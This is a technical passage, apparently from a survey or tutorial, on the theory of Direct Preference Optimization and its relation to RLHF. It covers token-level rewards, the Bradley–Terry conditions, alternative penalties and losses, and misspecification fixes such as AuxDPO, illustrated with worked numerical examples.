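Let s_t be the prompt together with the first t tokens of the response, and let a_t be the next token. Each token may earn a reward r(s_t, a_t), and judges compare the total rewards of two responses. Let V*(s) be the soft value of a partial response, meaning the best achievable average of the remaining rewards minus the remaining penalties. It is zero once the response has ended. Choosing a token earns the reward for that token and leads to the next partial response, so r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) plays the part that the reward played before. The same algebra gives

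β log( π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) = r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

When these equations are added up over all the tokens of a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value of the prompt, V*(s_0), remains. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms on the left also combine:

β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_0)

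This is the earlier equation for the reward, with V*(s_0) in place of β log Z(x), which has the same value. Two responses to one prompt start from the same s_0, so subtracting one total from the other cancels V*(s_0) and leaves the loss unchanged. *2D-DPO* (2024), a later variant of DPO, removes V*(s_0) from its token-level loss in the same way.

The three-response example illustrates this. The first token is A or B, each with a reference probability of 0.5. Response 1 is A alone. After B, the second token is C with probability 0.6 or D with probability 0.4, so response 2 is BC and response 3 is BD. All the reward comes with the last token. The soft value after B is log(0.6e + 0.4e²), or 1.523, and the soft value of the prompt is again 1.027. In response 3, the token B earns no reward directly, but it has an implicit reward of 1.523 − 1.027 = 0.496 because it makes the better responses possible.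 The token D has an implicit reward of 2 − 1.523 = 0.477. These sum to 0.973, as in the table.

Comparisons of complete responses cannot show which token the reward came from. If the reward of 2 for response 3 came entirely with its first token, judges would make the same choices, provided the totals for the other responses also stayed the same. *From r to Q* extends the idea of equivalent rewards to cover such cases. Let Φ be any function of the partial response that is zero at the end. Adding Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to the reward for each token changes the total for a response by −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every response to the prompt, so the preferences and the optimal policy do not change. The paper also proves that each token-level reward corresponds to exactly one set of optimal values. The proof relies on the fact that generation never returns to an earlier state, because text only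 grows.

The same researchers tested whether DPO learns anything useful about individual tokens by training Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. They then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and an entry-level job to a management one. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the erroneous tokens. The evidence is a few hand-picked examples, so it shows that DPO can assign credit to tokens but not how reliably.

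The most likely response under π* is the one with the highest total of reward and β log π_ref, so searching for more likely text should find text that judges prefer. Keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised win rates by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which the researchers take as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

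### Every reward has a matching policy

DPO replaces a separate reward model with the expression β log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues prove that this expression can represent any preferences that a reward model can, as long as the policy can be any distribution.

*Direct Preference Optimization* calls two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x), which sorts rewards into classes. Two lemmas show that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. The second lemma follows from the formula for π*, because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

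Their Theorem 1 assumes that β is positive and that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Every class then contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. To prove this, they subtract β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and by the equation for the reward it equals β log(π*/π_ref). In the example, the rewards (0, 1, 2) become (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973). The rewards (100, 101, 102) are in the same class and become the same three numbers.

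Each class contains only one reward of this form. If the implicit reward of a policy π′ equalled that of π plus f(x), then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. DPO selects the reward in each class that gives every prompt a soft value of zero.

Any policy that gives every response a positive probability is optimal for its own implicit reward. Substituting that reward, β log(π/π_ref), into the formula for π* gives Z(x) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1, so π* = π. The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this result. After the implicit reward is fitted to preferences, no second optimisation is needed, because the policy that defines the reward is already optimal for it.

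### What the derivation proves

The exact result needs four conditions:

- The judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true reward r*.
- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and the comparisons cover all pairs of responses to each prompt.
- The policy and the reward model can take any form.
- Both methods optimise their objectives completely, with unlimited data.

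Under these conditions, DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy, which is π* for the true reward.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability for each pair equals the true one, so at the minimum the DPO margin for every pair equals the difference in r*. The implicit reward is therefore in the same class as r*, and only π* has an implicit reward in that class. The reward model in RLHF minimises the same cross-entropy, so its reward is also in that class, and the reinforcement learning stage also ends at π*.

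If the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, DPO still minimises the same loss as reward-model training, over the same set of possible rewards. Where that loss has a minimum, the two methods agree on a reward, but that reward does not match the judges' preferences. For example, if preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C and C over A) and each pair is equally common, both methods return the reference policy.

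The guarantee that both methods lead to the same policy depends on the other conditions, but a real network cannot represent every policy, and real datasets compare very few of the possible responses. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly either method approaches π*, or which policy each will have reached when a developer stops training.

### Must the optimal policy prefer the preferred response?

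Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation hides another condition. For every pair in the data, they say, the optimal RLHF policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Otherwise DPO and RLHF "optimize fundamentally different objectives". The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and its condition is

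log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −[r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l)]/β

The condition fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response so strongly that the reward cannot make up for it.

To test the claim, suppose there are only two responses, and the reference policy gives the preferred one a probability of 0.05 and the rejected one 0.95. Let the reward difference and β both be 1. The left-hand side is log(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, and the right-hand side is −1, so the condition fails. The formula for π* gives the preferred response a probability of 0.05e/(0.05e + 0.95), or 0.125.

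For DPO, the judges choose the preferred response with probability σ(1), or 0.731, and the average loss is lowest at a margin of 1. The policy's log-odds for the preferred response must therefore be −2.94 + 1 = −1.94, which again gives a probability of 0.125. The two methods have the same optimum even though the condition fails.

The condition determines whether that shared optimum ranks the pair correctly. Here it ranks the pair incorrectly, because the policy produces the preferred response one time in eight, although judges favour it almost three times in four. This happens because the RLHF objective penalises movement away from the reference policy. For the policy to produce the preferred response half the time, β would have to fall to 0.34 or the judges' preference rise to 95%.

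Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had already separated the two questions. They prove that perfect optimisation by either method gives

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

where α is the true proportion of people who prefer y_w. In the test case this is (1/19) × 2.718, or 0.143, which corresponds to a probability of 0.125. The formula applies whether or not the resulting ranking is correct.

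Yang and colleagues concede parts of this in their appendices, where they write that substituting the policy for the reward is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours, and that RLHF also favours the rejected response when their condition fails. They argue that DPO still differs from RLHF because π* does not minimise the DPO loss in such cases. They prove this by showing that the loss falls when the margin rises slightly above its value at π*.

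That step treats each label as certain. In the test case, raising the margin from 1 to 1.2 lowers the loss on a pair labelled in favour of y_w from 0.313 to 0.263. But 27% of judges choose the other response, and with their labels included, the same change raises the average loss from 0.582 to 0.586. The step would also give the same numbers if the condition held, for example if the reference policy gave the preferred response a probability of 0.95, because the loss depends only on the margin. Yang and colleagues use the true preference probabilities in the other half of the proof, which shows that the methods agree when the condition holds. The apparent difference between the two situations comes from this switch between certain labels and true probabilities.

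Hard labels cause a problem for both DPO and RLHF. If each pair has one label and the policy can take any form, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best. The same is true of the reward model's loss, so its reward difference also grows without limit. Yang and colleagues compare DPO trained on hard labels with RLHF given the true reward, which a reward model trained on the same labels would not find. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing one person's recorded choice with unanimous agreement. Unanimity justifies an infinite ratio between the two probabilities, but a single choice is too little data to establish unanimity.

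### Weak gradients and wrong rankings in practice

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck because its gradient is small when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. They say training may then end with the preferred response more likely than before but still less likely than the rejected one. This is wrong about the start of training, when m is 0 for every pair. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−m), so this factor starts at 0.5 however poor the reference policy is.

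The claim is more plausible later in training. By the time the two responses in the test case are equally likely, the margin is 2.94 and the factor has fallen to 0.05. With β at 0.1, a more common setting, the factor would have fallen only to 0.43. If the preferred response starts much further behind the other, the slowdown is severe even with β at 0.1.

Such pairs are common in the paper's measurements. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The reference policy's log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward shifted that gap by only 0.20 on average. This implies an average reward difference of 0.02, which corresponds to a preference probability of 50.5% in the Bradley–Terry model. Real judgements are usually more decisive, so the reward scores were probably not on the scale the formula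 requires. But even a reward difference of 1 would shift the gap by only 10, well below the standard deviation of 46.7.

The spread is so wide partly because these are probabilities of whole responses. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, whatever its quality, and preferred responses are often longer. So a policy can give a good long answer a lower probability than a poor short one without being more likely to write poor answers overall. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about length, and do not recommend such rankings as a measure of a model's quality.

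Chen and colleagues measured how often trained models rank preference pairs correctly, to study what training achieves. Most of the models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several judgements per pair, the DPO-trained Zephyr-7B ranked 42% correctly, or 54% after an adjustment for length. Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained with RLHF, ranked 40% and 53% correctly. Under the formula for perfect optimisation, Zephyr would rank 90 to 100% correctly, depending on β. Those predictions may be too high, because α is set to 1 whenever a pair's few raters all agree, and the formula then gives a correct ranking for any reference policy. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the wrong rankings come mainly from training that stops well short of the optimum. They also found that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

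The same results show why accuracy figures for DPO need careful interpretation. A common measure counts a pair as correct if the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. In the test case, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are 0.92 for the preferred response and −0.08 for the rejected one, so the pair counts as correct even though the policy is seven times as likely to generate the rejected response.

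### A remedy that changes the target

Yang and colleagues propose a method called constrained preference optimisation (CPO). It adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for ranking each training pair correctly, with a weight γ. After an approximation, the loss becomes

−log σ( m − γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Subtracting γ forces the policy to reach a larger margin than DPO requires. In the test case, a γ of 0.092 raises the optimal probability of the preferred response from 0.125 to 0.5. The method therefore has a different optimum from the one RLHF and DPO share. This may well be desirable, but it changes the objective rather than repairing the derivation.

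The formula is also hard to apply as written to long responses, because their probabilities are so small that 1/π_ref would be far larger than every other term. The experiments used a γ of 0.25, so the probabilities were presumably rescaled somehow.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO did slightly better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges answers against those of a baseline model. Its length-corrected win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, CPO's win rate was 32.6% and DPO's was 28.9%, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly two points either way.

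The difference was much larger when the researchers deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used 20% of the data for this, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 17.2% and CPO's was 27.6%. With 40%, the figures were 16.0% and 24.3%. These results support the paper's warning that DPO inherits the faults of a poor reference policy. They do not show that RLHF would avoid those faults, because the experiment did not include RLHF and its objective has the same penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

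## A second derivation that starts from preference probabilities

The derivation from RLHF starts with a reward, which nobody observes. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) start with preference probabilities instead. They define an objective without a reward and prove that one version of it has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

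### An objective without a reward

For a given prompt, the policy π writes a response y, and a fixed comparison policy μ writes a rival y′. Usually μ is the model that generated the responses in the preference data. The objective is to maximise

E[ Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the average is over responses y from π and rivals y′ from μ. Azar and colleagues call this Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. Ψ can be any function that never decreases as the preference probability rises, and it sets how much a given chance of winning is worth. If Ψ(p) = p, the first term is simply the probability that the policy beats μ, and this choice leads to a different training method, identity preference optimisation.

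Neither μ nor the judges' preferences change during training, so the average of Ψ over rivals is a fixed number for each response:

g(y) = Σ_y′ μ(y′) Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))

The first term of the objective is therefore the policy's average of g. This is the RLHF objective with g as the reward, so the formula for the best policy applies again:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β) / Z

Nothing so far requires Bradley–Terry. Even cyclic preferences have a well-defined g and a single best policy, provided g is finite.

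### Log-odds lead back to RLHF

Now let Ψ be the log-odds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), and suppose that Bradley–Terry holds for some reward r. The log-odds of a preference are then r(y) − r(y′), which gives

g(y) = Σ_y′ μ(y′) [r(y) − r(y′)] = r(y) − Σ_y′ μ(y′) r(y′)

The last sum is the average reward of the comparison policy, a constant that does not affect which policy is best. The best policy is therefore the RLHF optimum for r, and Rafailov and colleagues had already shown that DPO has the same optimum. This is Proposition 1 of the paper.

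The earlier example had three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1. The objective uses only the log-odds between these responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds against response 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Log-odds against response 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-odds against response 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| g, if μ is the reference policy | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
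| g, if μ is uniform | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each version of g equals the rewards plus a constant, so both give the policy found before, with probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. With Ψ(p) = p, response 3 would get a probability of only 0.26, and the exact policy would depend slightly on μ.

The new form makes it easier to see that RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model rewards equal increases in log-odds equally. Raising a response's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.73 adds 1 to its log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.98 to 0.9925. Azar and colleagues consider this undesirable and argue that DPO tends to overfit because log-odds have no upper limit.

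### The objective and the loss are different functions

ΨPO with log-odds and the DPO loss are different objectives. ΨPO averages over responses sampled from the current policy and requires the true preference probability for each pair, whereas the DPO loss averages over a fixed set of pairs and requires only labels. Labels cannot replace the probabilities in ΨPO, because a single recorded choice counts as a probability of 1 or 0, whose log-odds are infinite. They work for cross-entropy because averaging it over many labels gives the same result as using the true probability.

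Under Bradley–Terry, the RLHF objective and the population DPO loss have the same best policy, but they can rank other policies differently. For example, suppose responses A and B have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 0.5. The best policy then gives A a probability of 0.88. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.99 has an expected reward minus KL penalty of 0.67, which is better than the reference policy's 0.50, but its population DPO loss is 0.714, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.693.

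If the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best policies differ too. DPO's fitted scores make each response's predicted win rate equal its actual win rate, while ΨPO averages log-odds. Azar and colleagues show how much the two policies can differ with a set of preferences over four responses, the first three of which form a cycle. The last two rows below assume β = 1, a uniform reference policy and equally common pairs.

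| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating response 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance of beating response 2 | 0.99 | – | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Chance of beating response 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |
| Chance of beating response 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Best policy, ΨPO with log-odds | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Best policy, DPO | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

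Response 1 has a higher probability under ΨPO because it is almost certain to beat response 2. If its probability of winning rose from 0.99 to 0.999, ΨPO would make response 1 the most probable response, at 0.50, while the DPO policy would barely change.

In the paper's experiment on these preferences, with β at 0.1, DPO chose response 1, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the preference of 0.99. That explanation doesn't fit the population loss, because when all pairs are equally common, DPO ranks responses by how often they win, and response 4 wins most often. The particular sample of preferences or unfinished training seems a more likely cause.

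### RLHF and DPO agree without Bradley–Terry

RLHF and DPO still share an optimum on preferences like these, because both minimise the same loss over the same set of rewards. Proposition 4, in the paper's appendix, proves this for any preferences, provided the reward model's loss has a minimum. If some policy had a lower DPO loss than the best policy for the fitted reward, its implicit reward would have a lower reward-model loss than the fitted reward. That is impossible, because the fitted reward minimises that loss.

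The loss has no minimum if the responses can be split into two groups so that every comparison between the groups goes the same way, because moving the groups' scores further apart always lowers it. For example, the choices a over b, b over c and a over c are consistent, but the proposition doesn't cover them because the loss has no minimum. If the third choice were c over a, the choices would contradict each other, but the proposition would cover them because the loss would have a minimum at equal scores.

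The proof still assumes an unrestricted policy and complete optimisation, and it requires both methods to use the same pairs. The shared policy is unique only if the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through other responses.

### Other penalties in place of KL

The partition function cancels in DPO because both responses answer the same prompt. Something similar happens for penalties other than KL. Let R(π) be any smooth penalty, and maximise expected reward minus βR(π) over policies whose probabilities sum to 1. The standard method introduces a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to enforce the sum. If every response has a positive probability at the optimum, then

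r(y) = β ∂R/∂π(y) + λ

Each prompt has only one λ, which enforces the constraint that its response probabilities sum to 1, so λ cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. For KL, the derivative is log(π/π_ref) + 1, which gives the DPO margin, and λ = β log Z(x) − β.

A usable loss must meet two more conditions. The derivative for a response must depend only on that response's own probabilities, or every pair would require a sum over all responses. The optimum must also give every response a probability above zero. If a response's probability is zero, the equation for that response gains a second multiplier, which stops the probability from going negative. This multiplier doesn't cancel because it is specific to that response.

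Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, work this out for f-divergences. These are penalties of the form Σ_y π_ref(y) f(u), where u is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The derivative is f′(u), which depends on one response only, and the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) )

Their theorem requires that the reference policy give every response a positive probability, that f′ be invertible, and that f′ be undefined at u = 0. For the penalties they use, f′ falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so the optimal policy also gives every response a positive probability. These conditions hold for KL, for forward KL, which is KL(π_ref‖π), and for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far both policies are from their average. The table gives the best policies for the three-response example, again with β = 1.

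| Penalty | f′(u) | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, as in DPO | log u + 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.566 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.813 |

In every row, f′ rises by 1 from each response to the next, so all three policies predict the same preferences.

The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², fails the third condition because its derivative, 2(u − 1), is only −2 at zero. When β is 0.25, the best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula then gives a reward difference of 0.6 between responses 2 and 1, but the true difference is 1. When β is above 0.35, every response has a positive probability and the formula is correct.

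Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH data with several penalties. Standard DPO had the highest preference accuracy, 67.2%, but the least varied responses. The Jensen–Shannon penalty gave 66.8% accuracy and slightly more variety, while forward KL gave the most variety but only 54.3% accuracy. If all the runs used the same β, as the shared training configuration suggests, then the penalties differed in strength as well as shape, so shape alone does not explain the trade-off between accuracy and variety.

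The formula suggests another reason for forward KL's poor accuracy. For forward KL, f′ starts at −1 and never exceeds 0, so making the preferred response more likely can add at most β to the margin. Any further increase has to come from making the rejected response less likely.

### Other models of choice and other losses

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces all three parts of the DPO derivation: the penalty, the model of choice and the loss. It starts from the theory of proper losses, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1971. Proper losses, such as cross-entropy, reward accurate probabilities.

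For the penalty, Zhou and colleagues imagine training in rounds and require that the policy from one round be the best starting point for the next. This leads to a Bregman divergence, which measures the gap at π between a convex function φ and its tangent at π_ref. If φ is Σ π log π, the divergence is KL. If φ is Σ π², it is the squared distance Σ (π − π_ref)². The multiplier λ cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt. Where a response has zero probability, they add its extra multiplier to its value, which is then no longer simply the reward.

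Their model of choice lets judges abstain. From a set of axioms about how preferences combine, they prove that

p(y ≻ y′) = F(u(y) − u(y′))

for some value u and some strictly increasing F, with F(z) + F(−z) at most 1. Any shortfall from 1 is the probability of abstaining. For example, let F(z) = σ(z − 1). Judges who compare two equally good responses choose each with probability 0.27 and abstain with probability 0.46. If the values differ by 3, they abstain only 10% of the time. Subtracting a constant inside the sigmoid is already common in variants of DPO, and the theory gives it an interpretation.

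Even in this general theory, a preference depends only on the difference between two values. If judges never abstain, the theory therefore excludes cyclic preferences, as Bradley–Terry does.

In their main theorem, Zhou and colleagues prove that some proper loss connects any strictly increasing curve ψ with any suitable model of choice. They conclude that developers can choose a loss without committing to a model of human choice, and that the loss need not be convex. A convex loss never curves downwards, which makes it easier to minimise. The theorem rules out losses that fall and then rise again, such as the squared loss in identity preference optimisation.

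The conclusion about convexity is correct, as the loss (1 − σ(m))² shows. This loss levels off at 1 for very negative margins m, so it is not convex. But if judges prefer A to B with probability p, its average is lowest when σ(m) = p, as with the log-sigmoid loss.

The claim that any increasing curve works is too strong for DPO-style training. A proper loss for a yes-or-no event has two halves, one for each outcome. The theorem lets ψ be one half and constructs the other to match, but DPO always puts the preferred response first and so applies the same curve to both outcomes. If judges prefer A with probability 0.8, the true log-odds are 1.39. With the exponential loss e^(−m), however, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 0.69, where σ(m) is only 0.67. In this case the error is easy to correct, because every margin is half its proper size and halving β restores the right policy.

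The non-convex loss that Zhou and colleagues tested has a worse problem. It follows e^(−m) for most margins but levels off at a value a when the margin is very negative. With a = 3, the average loss has a minimum at a finite margin only if fewer than 69% of judges prefer A. Above that share, it keeps falling as the margin grows, so an 80% majority pushes the margin up without limit, just as a unanimous one would.

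In their experiment with the small language model Gemma 2 2B, the model trained with the non-convex loss won 53.0% of comparisons against the model trained with the exponential loss at a = 3, 54.5% at a = 6 and 44.6% at a = 10. Each figure is an average of two runs, and the paper presents the results as a toy illustration. They show that a non-convex loss can train a model but do not compare it with DPO's own loss.

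### What a derivation can say for a loss

Together, these results make the derivation of DPO seem a weaker argument for its particular loss. Azar and colleagues choose log-odds for Ψ because doing so reproduces RLHF. Their proof doesn't show that average log-odds are worth maximising, and they recommend a different Ψ.

Preference data cannot determine the choice of penalty either. The three policies in the table of penalties fit the same preferences perfectly, yet one gives the best response a probability of 0.53 and another gives it 0.81. A developer has to choose between them on other grounds, such as how varied the responses should be or how stable training is.

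If Bradley–Terry holds, data are unlimited and the policy can take any form, every strictly proper loss that treats the two responses symmetrically and applies the sigmoid to the margin m leads to the same policy. The log-sigmoid loss and (1 − σ(m))² differ only in how they behave with limited data, deterministic labels and imperfect models, which these derivations leave out.

A loss can also be soundly derived but useless in practice. If the penalty is squared distance, the margin is 2β times the difference between π − π_ref for the preferred response and π − π_ref for the rejected one. Squared distance is a Bregman divergence, and λ cancels as it should. But a 100-token response may have a probability of around 10^−50, so even a thousandfold increase would leave the margin practically zero, and training would make no progress. The logarithm in KL avoids this because a thousandfold increase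 adds 6.9 to the log-ratio, however small the probability was.

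## What changes when the model cannot represent every policy

The formula for the optimal policy π* assumes that a policy can be any distribution over responses. A language model with eight billion parameters can represent far fewer distributions, because changing a single parameter alters the probabilities of many responses at once. Making the network larger does not always help. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for some ordinary language models and some simple pass-or-fail tests, no model that writes one token at a time can match the original model's distribution over passing responses. To match it, the model would have to compute at every token how likely each continuation is to pass, which can be much harder than checking a finished response.

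If the model cannot represent the target policy π*, which statisticians call misspecification, RLHF and DPO can end at different policies, even with unlimited data and judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*) holds for every policy, so RLHF with an accurate reward gives the policy with the smallest divergence from π* among those the model can represent. DPO gives the one whose implicit reward best predicts the judges' choices. If the model can represent π*, then π* is the best choice by both criteria.

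### DPO as a projection

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes DPO's compromise geometrically. A reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for every combination of prompt and response. The implicit rewards that a network can express form a curved surface in that space, with at most as many dimensions as the network has parameters. As in reward modelling, the population loss is a constant plus the KL divergence between true and predicted preferences, weighted by how often judges compared each pair. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the surface, using this weighted divergence as the measure of distance.

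If the true reward lies on the surface, the divergence reaches zero there and the counts do not affect which policy DPO learns. If it lies elsewhere, the model must mispredict the preferences for some pairs, and the counts determine which errors increase the divergence least. Changing how often each pair appears in the data then changes the policy DPO learns, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

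### A policy with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, and training can change only θ. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. In this example, β is 5.

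The log-ratios log(π/π_ref) are θ, −θ and 0, plus a constant that all three share. The constant cancels in every margin:

| Pair | DPO margin | True reward difference | θ that would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 3 | 5θ | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 over 2 | 10θ | −1 | −0.1 |
| 2 over 3 | −5θ | 2 | −0.4 |

No value of θ matches all three differences. If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, the loss depends almost entirely on that pair, so DPO sets θ to 0.2. The three weights are then 1.221, 0.819 and 1, which sum to 3.040, so the probabilities are 0.402, 0.269 and 0.329. The average reward is 2 × 0.402 + 3 × 0.269 + 1 × 0.329 = 1.94.

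DPO has made the best response the least likely and lowered the average reward, although every preference probability it learned from was correct. It learned that response 1 is better than response 3, but adjusting the only parameter that can reflect this also makes response 2 less likely.

In RLHF, a reward model that can give each response any score learns the rewards 2, 3 and 1, up to a constant. The second stage then finds the θ that maximises the average reward minus 5 times the KL divergence. Lowering θ moves probability from response 1 to response 2, and the best value of θ is −0.11.

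| Policy | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.402 | 0.269 | 0.329 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.085 | 0.305 | 0.362 | 0.333 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| RLHF | −0.11 | 0.297 | 0.371 | 0.332 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| π*, outside the family | – | 0.329 | 0.402 | 0.269 | 2.13 | 2.07 |

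With an accurate reward, RLHF can never end with a lower average reward than the reference policy it started from. The KL penalty is zero for the reference policy and never negative, so any policy that scores higher than the reference after the penalty is subtracted must also have a higher average reward.

The example needs lopsided data and a reward model with more freedom than the policy. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction only when comparisons of responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the total. Suppose also that the reward model could only assign scores of the form u, −u and 0, which are the differences the policy can express. Fitting the same data would give u = 1, and the best policy for that reward again has θ = 0.2, so RLHF would make the same mistake as DPO.

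### Rewards that RLHF cannot tell apart

To correct DPO, Gopalan and colleagues study how RLHF behaves when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference. They approximate the expected reward as a linear function of the parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic one.

In the example, the derivative of log π with respect to θ at the start is 1 for response 1, −1 for response 2 and 0 for response 3. The slope of the expected reward is the average of reward times derivative, (2 − 3 + 0)/3 = −1/3. The average squared derivative is 2/3, so the KL divergence is about θ²/3. RLHF therefore maximises −θ/3 − 5θ²/3, which gives θ = −0.1 and an average reward of 2.03, close to the exact optimum. With many parameters, the slope becomes a vector and the average squared derivative a matrix, the Fisher information. The solution is a natural gradient step, a standard reinforcement learning update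 in which distance is measured by how much the policy's probabilities change.

The slope depends only on the difference between the rewards of responses 1 and 2, so in this approximation the rewards (2, 3, 1), (2, 3, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) all lead to the same policy. The last is the implicit reward at θ = −0.1, leaving out the shared constant. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, every reward equals the approximate implicit reward of its RLHF policy plus a remainder δ that has no effect on the slope. For the reward (2, 3, 1), δ is (2.5, 2.5, 1).

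Their method, AuxDPO, treats δ as extra variables and trains them together with the policy. It adds δ to the implicit reward of each response, and requires that δ, averaged against the derivatives of log π_ref, come to zero. In the example this means δ₁ = δ₂. The three margins can now all be correct:

- 1 over 2: 10θ = −1, so θ = −0.1.
- 1 over 3: 5θ + δ₁ − δ₃ = 1, so δ₁ − δ₃ = 1.5.
- 2 over 3: −5θ + δ₂ − δ₃ = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, as required.

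Since every prediction is right, the counts no longer matter, as long as the comparisons link all three responses.

AuxDPO's accuracy depends on how good the approximation is. Gopalan and colleagues ran this example with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of every other pair. Their DPO results match a β of 1. DPO reached θ = 0.40 and an average reward of 1.90, while AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and 2.20. The exact RLHF optimum for β = 1 is close to θ = −1, with an average reward of about 2.42, so AuxDPO moved θ in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have. Language-model training often uses a β of about 0.1, where the approximation may be worse.

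### AuxDPO on language models

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, using two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each, and RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with chosen and rejected responses. They trained each model on either 80% of the benchmark or UltraFeedback, a large general-purpose preference dataset. A pair counted as correct if the model scored the chosen response higher. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the untrained model.

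| Model and benchmark | DPO, benchmark data | AuxDPO, benchmark data | DPO, UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
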